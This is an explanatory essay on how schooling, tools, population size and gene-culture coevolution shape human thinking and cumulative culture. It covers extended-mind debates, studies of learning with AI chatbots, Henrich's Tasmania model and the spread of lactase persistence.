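Schooling may improve something more basic than reasoning, such as the ability to control one's own thoughts, which psychologists call executive function. It includes holding information in mind, resisting impulses, and switching between rules. Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025) notes that tests of it are part of national and international norms for child development, as though every healthy child developed these skills in the same way.

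Almost all the evidence had come from societies with universal schooling, so Kroupin, Henrich and colleagues tested 283 children and teenagers in Britain, Bolivia and the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola. In Kunene they could compare schooled and unschooled children from the same closely related peoples. In one task, children sorted cards by one rule, colour or shape, and then had to switch to the other. Nearly all British children can do this by age five. The table shows how many children over ten kept using the first rule.

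| Group | Schooling | Over ten and did not switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Good | None |
| Kunene, schooled | Good | 1 of 41 (2%) |
| Tsimane', Bolivia | Limited; pupils and teachers often lacked a common language | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| Kunene, unschooled | None | 7 of 20 (35%) |

In a memory test, 27 of the 76 British children could repeat more than four words from a random list, compared with only seven of the other 207 children, although the British children were the youngest group on average. All the British children and 91% of the schooled Kunene children repeated at least two words in reverse order, but most of the children without good schooling did not, even after several explanations with examples.

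The children generally understood the instructions. For instance, at least nine in ten in every group passed the first stage of the card task. It is also implausible that a third of the older unschooled children had less mental control than a British five-year-old, since ten-year-olds in Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings. Kroupin and colleagues conclude that the tests partly measure skills that children pick up in a schooled society, such as following arbitrary rules about things that don't matter to them.

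I find this convincing as a criticism of the tests, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from lessons. The Kunene children weren't assigned to school at random, and families who send their children may differ in other ways. One task asked children to name as many animals or foods as they could in two minutes. School made little difference within Kunene, but British children named at least 13 more than any other group after allowing for age and sex. Growing up in an industrial society, or knowing more words for such things, seems to matter more on this task.

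The results also help to interpret studies within rich countries. *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation* (Petrova, 2025) reports that schooling improved executive function more than growing older did. School may strengthen self-control in general, or it may give children practice at the kind of task the tests contain. The Scottish study found no benefit of extra years of education for repeating numbers backwards, but in Kunene school made a very large difference to repeating words backwards. Perhaps some schooling is enough to learn how to do these tasks, and more adds little.

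### What carries over to new problems

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another only if the two share elements. Their opponents thought that education strengthened the mind as a whole, as exercise strengthens a muscle. The Vai results fit Thorndike and Woodworth's view well. Writing letters helped people explain a board game, because both involve informing someone who knows nothing about the subject, but it did not help them sort pictures.

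Schooling has wider effects because it covers more kinds of task and because of how teachers present them. Scribner and Cole suggest that pupils get a lot of practice in treating each problem as an example of a general type. Without such practice, people may not find more than one way to sort the same objects. In earlier work by Cole and John Gay in Liberia, unschooled Kpelle farmers could all sort a set of cards by colour, shape or number, but 35% did not find a second way to sort them and 84% did not find a third, though they had as much time as they wanted.

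How useful this habit is depends on where a person lives. People in industrial societies constantly deal with forms, exams, timetables and software, which all require applying arbitrary rules to unfamiliar material. A skill that helps with all of these is broad, even if it is not *g*. A Kpelle farmer in the 1960s faced few such problems, so the same skill would have been nearly as specialised there as the ability to read a script used only by one's neighbours.

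There is less evidence about how the extra test points affect people's lives. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob cite a study in which raising the school leaving age improved health and wellbeing as well as IQ, but they know of none that tested whether the higher IQ caused the other improvements. Kroupin and colleagues likewise know of no research linking executive-function scores to how people's lives turn out in places without widespread schooling. They do mention that adults who had mostly never been to school did better than schooled adults from Western countries in an experiment on flexible thinking that used less arbitrary choices than the standard tests.

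## Are tools and records part of the mind that thinks?

Schooling changes what people can do on their own, while notebooks, charts and calculators change what people can do while they have them. Whether such tools upgrade the mind depends on what the mind includes. Writing improved only the thinker's surroundings if the thinker is the brain alone, but it changed the thinker if the thinker is a person together with a notebook, or a whole crew with its instruments. In that second case, Yudkowsky's objection that writing and science left the brain much as it was would be weaker, because the brain was only one of the parts doing the thinking.

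### Otto's notebook

Extended cognition is the view that tools and records outside the head can be parts of a thinking process. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known argument for it in *The extended mind* (1998). They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to imagine a shape turned 90 degrees, but about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often turn it on the screen just to find out whether it will fit.

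Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They think this rotation would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Under their rule, which philosophers now call the parity principle, a process that we would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count as thinking when it happens elsewhere.

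Clark and Chalmers's main example is about belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, so he checks his notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the information was just as available to guide his actions. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a different belief, even with the same brain.

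Only some records count as part of the mind. Otto's notebook counts because he rarely acts without checking it when it is relevant, can find things in it easily, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that a belief requires this. They thought the internet of 1998 would fail several of these conditions for most people.

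The first section used portability to test whether an invention upgrades the mind, and Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers agree that the abilities people always carry with them are worth studying, but they argue that reliable access is what matters. Inga cannot use her memory while she is asleep, yet we still say she has her beliefs. By this standard, someone who always has a calculator within reach also carries the ability to calculate.

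### One position fix

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a larger unit, the navigation team of a US Navy ship. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats the whole team as a single thinking system, an approach known as distributed cognition. Near a harbour, up to ten people work out the ship's position together, usually every three minutes. The table shows one of these position "fixes", based on Charles Bazerman's summary in *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of the book.

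| Crew member | What they work from | What they pass on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two bearing-takers, one on each side of the ship | Three landmarks, seen through a sight with a compass scale | A number for each landmark |
| Recorder | Numbers heard over the intercom | A written log, also read aloud |
| Plotter | The numbers and a chart | Three lines on the chart, which show the ship's position |
| Navigator and assistant | The chart, the log and other readings, such as depth | Orders to the helmsman |

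A bearing gives the direction of a landmark in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 090, it is due east of the ship, so the ship is on a line running due west from the lighthouse. If a water tower bears 000, it is due north, and the ship is on a line running due south from the tower. The ship is where the two lines cross. The plotter adds a third line as a check. The three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at exactly one point, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle bigger.

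The team divides the work of turning the sight of three landmarks into a point on the chart. The bearing-takers see the landmarks but do not determine where the ship is. Seifert and Hutchins note in *Learning from Error* that, to a bearing-taker, a bearing may be no more than three digits on a scale. The plotter has to work out the direction the digits stand for, but starts from someone else's reading.

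The teams made surprisingly many mistakes but caught nearly all of them before anyone outside the team could notice. The triangle exposed some, and crew members overheard others. Sailors start with the simplest jobs and work their way up, so the people checking a number had usually done the job that produced it. The team was therefore more reliable than its members, and no one could have predicted this by testing each sailor alone.

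However, one person can do the whole job, and usually does on the open sea. The team is necessary near land because the work may come too fast for one person. It adds speed and error-checking, neither of which requires a kind of thought beyond any individual.

When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the team had to correct its bearings by hand. Each sailor adjusted to what the others were doing, and they settled into a way of dividing the arithmetic that nobody had planned. Hutchins argues in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991) that the organisation found the solution before any of its members did.

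Hutchins also argues that navigation tools replace a hard task with one people are good at, such as lining up a protractor and seeing where lines cross. He denies that the tools amplify anyone's mental abilities. Written numerals similarly replace a feat of memory with a series of small steps on paper.

### Does the pencil think?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Their point is that one thing can be closely connected to another without being part of it. A nerve makes a muscle contract but is not part of the muscle. Otto's notebook could likewise affect his thinking without being part of it.

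Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa say that thinking must involve states with a meaning of their own. The ink in Otto's notebook refers to 53rd Street only because people have agreed on how to use such marks, whereas in their view a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. They add that the brain processes information very differently from any tool, which is why it can recognise faces but cannot play a DVD. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

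In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies to Adams and Aizawa that the two sides have largely misunderstood each other. A single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 any more than a pencil does. Clark finds it almost meaningless to ask whether either is "cognitive" by itself, since what matters is whether it belongs to a system that thinks. He adds that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles, whose meaning is set by convention. Adams and Aizawa respond that the convention explains how people came to have such images, but not what gives an image in the head its meaning.

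The example of the nerve and the muscle refutes the view that being connected to a mind is enough to make something part of it. But it does not refute Clark and Chalmers' main argument, which also relies on what the notebook does for Otto.

The philosopher Robert Rupert makes a different objection in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He argues that thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily on things outside it, a view known as embedded cognition. Michael Wheeler uses a jigsaw puzzle to explain the difference between embedded and extended cognition. On the embedded view, moving the pieces around makes the puzzle easier for the brain to solve, while on the extended view the pieces are part of what does the thinking.

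Rupert argues that the embedded view explains the same facts with fewer changes to existing theory, and that notebooks lack the quirks that psychologists study in human memory. For example, people who have memorised pairs of words find it harder to learn new pairs that reuse the first words, and they remember things better if they produced them themselves. Old entries in Otto's notebook don't make it harder to store new ones. Clark replies that a memory need not have human quirks to be a memory. If Martians never confused old pairs with new ones, we would still say that they remembered things. But he also concedes, in a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, that the organism, and especially its brain, remains the core of the system and its most active part.

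The philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny accepts that a mind can extend into a notebook, but he regards this as an extreme case of a more common kind of support, which he calls scaffolding. Human digestion depends on cooking, yet it would be odd to call a saucepan part of the stomach. Sterelny rates each support for thinking by how much its user trusts it, how closely the user and the support have adapted to each other, and whether it serves one person or many. Otto's notebook is at the extreme on all three, but a library is not, because it serves everyone and isn't tailored to any one reader.

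Sterelny's account fits cumulative culture best. He thinks the most important supports are those that one generation collectively provides for the next, and these are the least like Otto's notebook. If so, writing could transform what people were able to think even if hardly any text became part of anyone's mind.

### Predictions and descriptions

Much of this dispute is about how to describe facts that both sides accept. Both expect Otto to get lost without his notebook. Rupert and Clark agree that the notebook lacks the quirks of human memory, but disagree about whether this disqualifies it from being part of his mind. A society with writing makes the same discoveries whether or not its books count as parts of minds, so the choice of description doesn't affect *k*, the amount of further improvement that each improvement produces, as long as one counts everything that people discover with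 their tools.

Some of the claims make predictions. Adams and Aizawa doubt that scientists will find psychological laws that cover brains and tools together, while Clark thinks they might. Hutchins's approach implies that changing the instruments can change a team's error rate even if the sailors stay the same. Seifert and Hutchins suggested giving bearing-takers a display of the full circle of directions, so that they would notice when a number was implausible. But Rupert could also expect this to work. If it did, that would be a reason to study the whole team, but it would not show that the display was part of the team's mind.

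The most useful prediction is about what happens when the tool is gone. In 1991 the psychologist Gavriel Salomon and colleagues distinguished the effects *with* a technology, which people get while using it, from the effects *of* it, which remain afterwards. People who have learned mental abacus keep the gain without the physical beads, but a borrowed calculator helps only until it is returned. A tool can also leave its user worse off than someone who never had it, because it did work that would have been good practice.

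### Memory and the internet

Psychologists call it "cognitive offloading" when someone uses an action or a tool to reduce mental work, such as by writing a shopping list. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues tested offloading to computers in a set of experiments. In one, people typed trivia into a computer and remembered less of it if they believed the computer would save it. In another, people who had just tried to answer hard questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words such as "Google", as though they were already thinking about looking up the answers.

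A large project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* failed to reproduce the result about colours in 2018, and Guido Hesselmann found no conclusive evidence for it in 2020. The result about saved trivia has more support. In 2021 Jonathan Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remembered saved information less well, but only if they had first had reason to think that saving worked reliably. This condition fits Clark and Chalmers's emphasis on reliable access.

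Offloading can also free memory for other material. In experiments that Storm and Sean Stone published in 2015, people who saved one file before studying a second remembered more of the second. So poorer recall of the saved file may be part of a sensible division of labour.

Taking a photo of something can make people remember it less well, perhaps because using a camera distracts them from what they are looking at. New Scientist cites a 2018 study of people taking photos in museums as evidence that they subconsciously rely on their phones to remember for them. But in experiments that Julia Soares and Storm published that year, people remembered a picture less well after photographing it even when they then had to delete the photo. If they had been relying on the phone, deleting the photo should have removed the effect.

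These experiments tested only whether people remembered particular items over a short period, so they do not show that the internet has weakened memory in general.

### Writing and learning with AI

An AI system can do more of a task than a notebook can, so it can leave its user with less practice. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. Recordings of electrical activity also showed weaker connections between brain areas in the ChatGPT users while they wrote.

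The memory result could be explained if people remember best what they produce themselves, and it does not show that anyone became a worse writer. The experiment's best evidence of a lasting effect comes from a later session in which ChatGPT users had to write unaided. Their brain connectivity was still weaker than that of people who had practised without ChatGPT. But only nine people switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided, and they had also had less practice at writing that way.

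Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested learning more directly in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). During mathematics practice, one group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and was not supposed to reveal answers, and a third had only their books and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

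| Students' help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Both versions produced large gains during use, but the gains did not last. The ordinary chatbot left students worse off, probably because many of them just asked it for the answer.

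Adults learning a professional skill had a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with a new software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and were not reliably faster at the tasks. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it do the coding, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

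Lasting gains are possible, however. Greg Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active classroom lesson on the same material. The students took the test soon afterwards, so it is unclear how long the advantage lasted. Together, the trials suggest that learning depends heavily on whether the learner or the system does the reasoning during practice.

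In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark responds to worries about generative AI. He recalls that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared that writing would make people forgetful. In Clark's view, humans have always built thinking systems out of brains and other things, so it is a mistake to measure a mind by what the brain can do alone. He cites research on the board game Go, in which professionals began to play more original moves after programs surpassed them, and did not merely repeat the programs' moves. Professionals compete without a program's help, so they keep this gain when the tool is absent.

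Go players are a favourable case. They already had years of training, and they study the programs' moves to win games on their own. A student who wants to finish an assignment has less reason to study a program's output.

Clark thinks some reliance can be harmful. He wants people to become better at judging when to trust an AI system, and he told New Scientist that offloading can lead to more offloading and that dependence on online services leaves people vulnerable if the services fail. This advice is in tension with the case of Otto, because Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly on the grounds that he trusted it without checking. Otto had written every entry himself, whereas someone who trusts a chatbot in the same way accepts claims they have never examined. The more fully their trust meets Clark and Chalmers's test, the more damage the chatbot's errors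 can do.

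## What sets the speed at which cultural knowledge accumulates?

People can add to what earlier generations knew only if they first learn most of it and still have time to invent. Population size matters too, because a skill that one learner fails to master may survive if many others are trying to learn it.

### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a skill that is hard to copy, such as making fishing nets. Each learner tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most fall short because they forget a step or misunderstand what they saw, but a few do better through luck or experiment. If there are enough learners, the best will probably surpass the person they copied, and the next generation will copy that learner.

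Henrich gives each person a skill score, *z*, and assumes that the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high scores. If the curve peaks at *a* and has spread β, the average score is *a* + 0.577β. The best of *N* people scores about β ln *N* above that average, where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*.

The learners' scores follow a curve of the same shape, but its peak is below the best person's score by an amount α, the typical loss in copying. The long tail raises the learners' average slightly above that peak, so on average they fall short of the best person by α − 0.577β. The change in average skill is the best person's lead minus this shortfall:

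Δ*z* = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

A large α means the skill is hard to copy. A large β means learners end up with very different versions of it, which helps because the next generation copies only the best one. Average skill stays the same when the number of learners, *N*, is e^(α/β − 0.577), and decays when there are fewer. The table shows this threshold for three skills, and the change in average skill per generation when β is 1.

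| α/β | Learners it takes to keep the skill | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | About 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | About 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | About 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, people keep improving at the easiest of these skills but start to lose the one of medium difficulty.

The rate of accumulation rises only with the logarithm of population size. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β to the change in each generation, whether it goes from 500 to 1,000 or from one million to two million. Teaching that reduces α by 0.69β has the same effect as doubling the population. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, likewise think that accumulation probably depends far more on how reliably people preserve information than on how efficiently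 they refine it. But teaching can also make everyone's attempts more alike. If it halves both α and β, the threshold doesn't change, but a skill above it improves only half as fast.

The logarithm comes from having everyone copy one person in one skill. Separate inventions may add up differently. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* points out that a large group will invent more tools because it contains more inventors. Twice as many people could produce up to twice as many inventions if they did not duplicate each other's work.

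### Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few kinds of tools. Their ancestors walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets.

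Some skills seem to have disappeared after Tasmania separated from mainland Australia. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from about the last 3,500 years. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools, which Henrich considers easier to copy, became slightly finer over the same period.

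Henrich assumes that the Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else but had too few people to learn from. He starts with an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, leaves out children and older people, and counts only one sex because men and women did different work. That leaves 800 to 1,000 learners for each skill, enough to keep the first skill in the table but not the second. But nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian skill, so the model shows only that isolation could have caused such losses.

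Climate is a poor explanation of the small toolkit. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder climate and ate similar food, yet they had bows, fishing nets and sewn capes. They also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north, as Henrich's model would require.

The evidence for the losses is weaker than it first appears. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough stone. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make, so Henrich's model implies they should have lost those first. One archaeologist has also questioned the fish bones, suggesting that they came from the stomachs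 of seals.

The two sides even disagree about how good the Tasmanians' boats were. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the more difficult things the Tasmanians made, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming in cold water. He adds that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never fished as if they had stopped. He may be right, but Tasmania is good evidence only for slow invention, which is different from the loss of existing skills.

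### Islands and hunter-gatherers

The Pacific islands allow a broader test. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. It scored each tool by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16, according to the science writer Ridley.

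Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii thus had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tools. There were exceptions, such as the 8,000 Trobriand Islanders, who had 19 kinds, fewer than the 1,500 people of Tikopia. Better fishing may also have allowed the larger populations to grow.

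Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population with at least one other plausible cause, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two, the one on Oceania and one on 45 food-producing societies, supported a role for population. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013) reports that population accounted for 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts in a further sample of 40 food-producing societies. Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no such link.

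*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, argues that these studies counted the wrong people. The relevant population is everyone who shares information, and hunter-gatherers often learn from neighbouring groups that a census would count separately. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test until someone measures that contact. Vaesen and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern among food producers. Larger societies have more specialists, who practise one craft for longer, and this could produce better tools even if no learner were exceptionally gifted.

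They also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best person in the group. In their simulations, there was no link between population size and skill when people learned only from parents or only copied the majority. Henrich and colleagues answer that people usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is clearly better. In Henrich's equation, copying the best person only a tenth of the time makes every change a tenth as fast but leaves the threshold the same.

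That last result depends on the generous assumption that children who copy their parents end up as good as them on average. If they lost as much skill as other learners do and copied their parents half the time, the threshold of 616 would rise to roughly 380,000, which no small society could have met. So either parents pass on skills with very little loss, or copying is easier than the table's figures imply.

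### Experiments on group size

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues used a computer game to test the effect of group size. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students played in groups of two to sixteen and could earn points by making a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and to improve on what they had seen.

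Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex and colleagues replied that the result depends on whether one analyses individuals or groups. A group of sixteen can easily have a better top player than a pair, even if its typical member is no better. In Henrich's model the top player matters most, because the next generation copies that player.

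Having more people to learn from can also distract learners. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. The planes flew further over the generations only when people saw a single design, and even then they improved about as much as when people practised alone. The experimenters suspected that several designs were too many to keep in mind. Someone with years to learn a craft would have less trouble with this than a student in a short experiment.

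### The collective brain

Henrich's model treats the group mainly as a source of exceptional individuals. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that societies and their social networks themselves act as "collective brains". In *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna told LSE that "it's better to be social rather than smart". New ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas, and all three happen more often when people meet others who know different things.

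In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich compares two imaginary populations, "geniuses" and "butterflies". One in ten geniuses works out a certain invention alone, but only one in a thousand butterflies does. Each genius has one friend, and each butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend. In the long run, about 18% of the geniuses have the invention, compared with 99.9% of the butterflies.

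The numbers are made up, and they describe how an invention spreads rather than how often people come up with new ones. They still show how a society can be more capable than one whose members are individually cleverer. Muthukrishna and Henrich also suggest that a better collective brain makes its members more inventive, because they grow up with more ideas to work with. They think this may help explain the rise in IQ scores.

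Researchers expect innovation to depend on how much contact people have, how accurately they copy each other and how much their ideas vary. More contact can reduce variation, since people who all talk to each other may settle on the same approach. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this with a game in which players combined ingredients into a virtual medicine, as Electronic Specifier describes in *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology*. Groups split into partly separate teams produced more complex remedies than groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work, because the teams explored different options before sharing them.

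### More to combine, but more to learn

People who know more have more chances to find a useful combination of ideas. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, a hundred can form 4,950, and a thousand can form almost half a million, though most pairs are useless. Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) argue in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* that culture can grow exponentially only if it makes people more creative in this way, and that passing knowledge on faithfully is not enough.

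In the earlier toy model, where each generation works out ten skills and passes on 90% of what it knows, knowledge levels off at 100 skills. If people also work out one extra skill for every twenty they know, it levels off at 200. If they work out one extra for every five, it never levels off. A skill lasts ten generations on average, so it leads to half a further skill at the lower rate and two at the higher rate. The number of further skills each skill leads to is the feedback multiplier, *k*.

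People must learn existing ideas before they can combine them. In 2011 Alex Mesoudi built models in which knowledge takes longer to acquire as it accumulates, and found that the amount of knowledge eventually reaches a limit because nobody has time to add more.

Knowledge accumulates more slowly as each generation has to spend more time learning what is already known. Suppose people have 40 years for learning and inventing, must learn everything first, and produce new material that takes one year to learn for every ten years they spend inventing. The first generation has nothing to learn and adds four years' worth of material. The second has 36 years left for inventing and adds 3.6, and the third adds 3.24. The additions keep shrinking, so the total never passes 40 years' worth.

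Science has not obviously reached such a limit. In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price found that the number of papers in many fields doubled every 10 to 15 years, though he expected this growth to level off. The number of papers is also a poor measure of knowledge, since it rises when more people become scientists even if each discovers less.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones looked for signs that inventors have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that they can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field. Both responses make each inventor less able to innovate alone, so inventors increasingly work in teams.

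US patent records from the last quarter of the 20th century fit this account. Inventors' average age at first patent rose by roughly seven months per decade, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields. In later work on Nobel laureates and famous inventors, Jones estimated that the age at which they began important work rose from about 23 to about 31 over the century. They did not make up for the later start by staying productive for longer.

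Each trend could have another cause. Universities may demand longer training than research requires, and cheap communication makes teamwork easier. But Jones (2005), an earlier version of the paper, also predicted that fields with more to learn would have narrower specialists and larger teams. Their inventors would not start later, however, because few people would choose a career that took much longer to enter without paying more. The patent data fitted these predictions too, which makes the burden of knowledge a more convincing explanation than a general fashion for longer degrees or bigger teams.

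### How people reduce the cost of learning

Mesoudi also considered inventions that make learning easier, such as better teaching. In the 40-year example, teaching everything in half the time would double the limit, and the first generation to benefit would have more years left to invent. But there would still be a limit, so people would have to keep improving their teaching to keep raising it.

A better theory or notation can reduce the amount there is to learn. Cardano had to treat thirteen types of cubic equation separately, while a student today learns one general form. Knowledge can therefore grow faster than the time needed to learn it. Mesoudi's limit is most severe in subjects where new findings add to the old ones instead of replacing them.

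Writing lets people look up what they have not memorised, and it makes the loss of a skill less likely. In Henrich's model, if an outstanding net-maker dies without a good pupil, the improvement is lost. If the net-maker leaves a clear written description, someone may recover the improvement generations later, even in a small population. Writing preserves a proof or a recipe better than it preserves a craft, because many of the movements that matter in a craft are hard to put into words.

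Division of labour does the most to relax the limit set by how much one person can learn, since ten specialists can together know far more than anyone could learn in a lifetime. However, an idea that combines two specialities now requires two people to meet and understand each other, whereas one person who knew both could have had it alone. Ten fields can be paired in 45 ways and a hundred in 4,950, so as fields multiply, people find it harder to cover the combinations that make accumulated knowledge so productive.

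## Did human genes change in response to culture?

The limits in the last section apply if the learners stay the same. Over enough generations, however, a practice can change which genes help people survive and have children. If the changed bodies or brains then support more of the practice, or make new practices possible, the process can reinforce itself. Biologists call this gene-culture coevolution.

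If culture led to genetic changes in the human brain, it helped improve the organ that produces culture. But the best-documented genetic change in response to culture affects digestion.

### Drinking milk as an adult

Children digest lactose, the main sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people make very little of it after early childhood. In Europe, one genetic variant keeps people making lactase for life, and a single copy is enough.

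People were drinking milk long before the lactase persistence variant was common. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) draws on 6,899 traces of animal fat in pottery from 554 sites. People in north-west Anatolia were keeping milk in pots in the seventh millennium BCE, and the first farmers took dairying into most of Europe. The earliest known carrier of the variant lived around 4700–4600 BCE, and the variant reached appreciable levels only by about 2000 BCE.

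The variant then spread quickly. *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe* (Burger, Link and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 people who died in a battle at Tollense in northern Germany with later groups. Everyone has two copies of the gene, and the table shows the share of copies that carried the variant.

| Group | Approximate date | People tested | Copies with the variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
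| Tollense, Germany | 1250 BCE | 14 | 7% |
| Lichtenstein Cave, Germany (a family grave) | 900 BCE | 34 | 29% |
| Kivutkalns, Latvia | 700 BCE | 8 | 57% |
| Bavaria | 500 CE | 21 | 52% |
| People of northern ancestry in Hungary | 500 CE | 13 | 73% |
| People of northern and western European descent | Today | 96 | 75% |

Burger and colleagues estimate that people with two copies of the variant left about 6% more surviving children than people with none, and people with one copy about 3% more. The ratio of gene copies with the variant to those without it would then grow by about 3% per generation. After 130 generations, the variant would have risen from 7% of gene copies to nearly 80%, close to the actual figure.

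The samples are small, and other estimates of the advantage are lower, often between 1% and 2%. Migration could also have spread the variant, but Burger and colleagues did not find it in any of 37 early people from eastern Europe and the steppe, the region some geneticists had suggested as its source. In Germany the rise was largely over by the Middle Ages. Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues (2014) found in *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* that 72% of the people in a medieval German sample could digest milk, about the same as today.

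The variant does not seem to have spread faster where people used more milk. In the pottery study, a model in which selection varied with the amount of milk in pots explained the ancient DNA no better than one with constant selection. Milk also does little harm to healthy adults without the variant. In a large British sample, about 92% of adults without the variant mainly use fresh cow's milk.

The study proposes that famine and disease drove the selection. Diarrhoea is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill a starving one, and people short of food are more likely to drink fresh milk. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection varied with fluctuations in population than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it varied with settlement density. Population fluctuations and settlement density are only indirect signs of famine and infection, but they fit the evidence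 better than milk use does.

Dairying changed human genes, but it is much less clear that this genetic change then affected dairying. In Britain and western France, the share of pots with milk fat gradually fell as the lactase persistence variant spread. People without the variant could also eat yogurt and cheese. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that fermenting milk into yogurt reduces its lactose, and that making cheese removes much of it with the whey. *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* (Callaway, 2022) notes that dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where adults who can digest lactose have never been common.

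### The cultural brain hypothesis

Our ancestors' brains more than tripled in size over the last few million years. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) argue that brains could grow this much because the benefits of knowledge outweighed the drawbacks of a bigger brain. They assume that bigger brains have drawbacks but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive or have more offspring. An animal can gain this knowledge through its own trial and error or from others.

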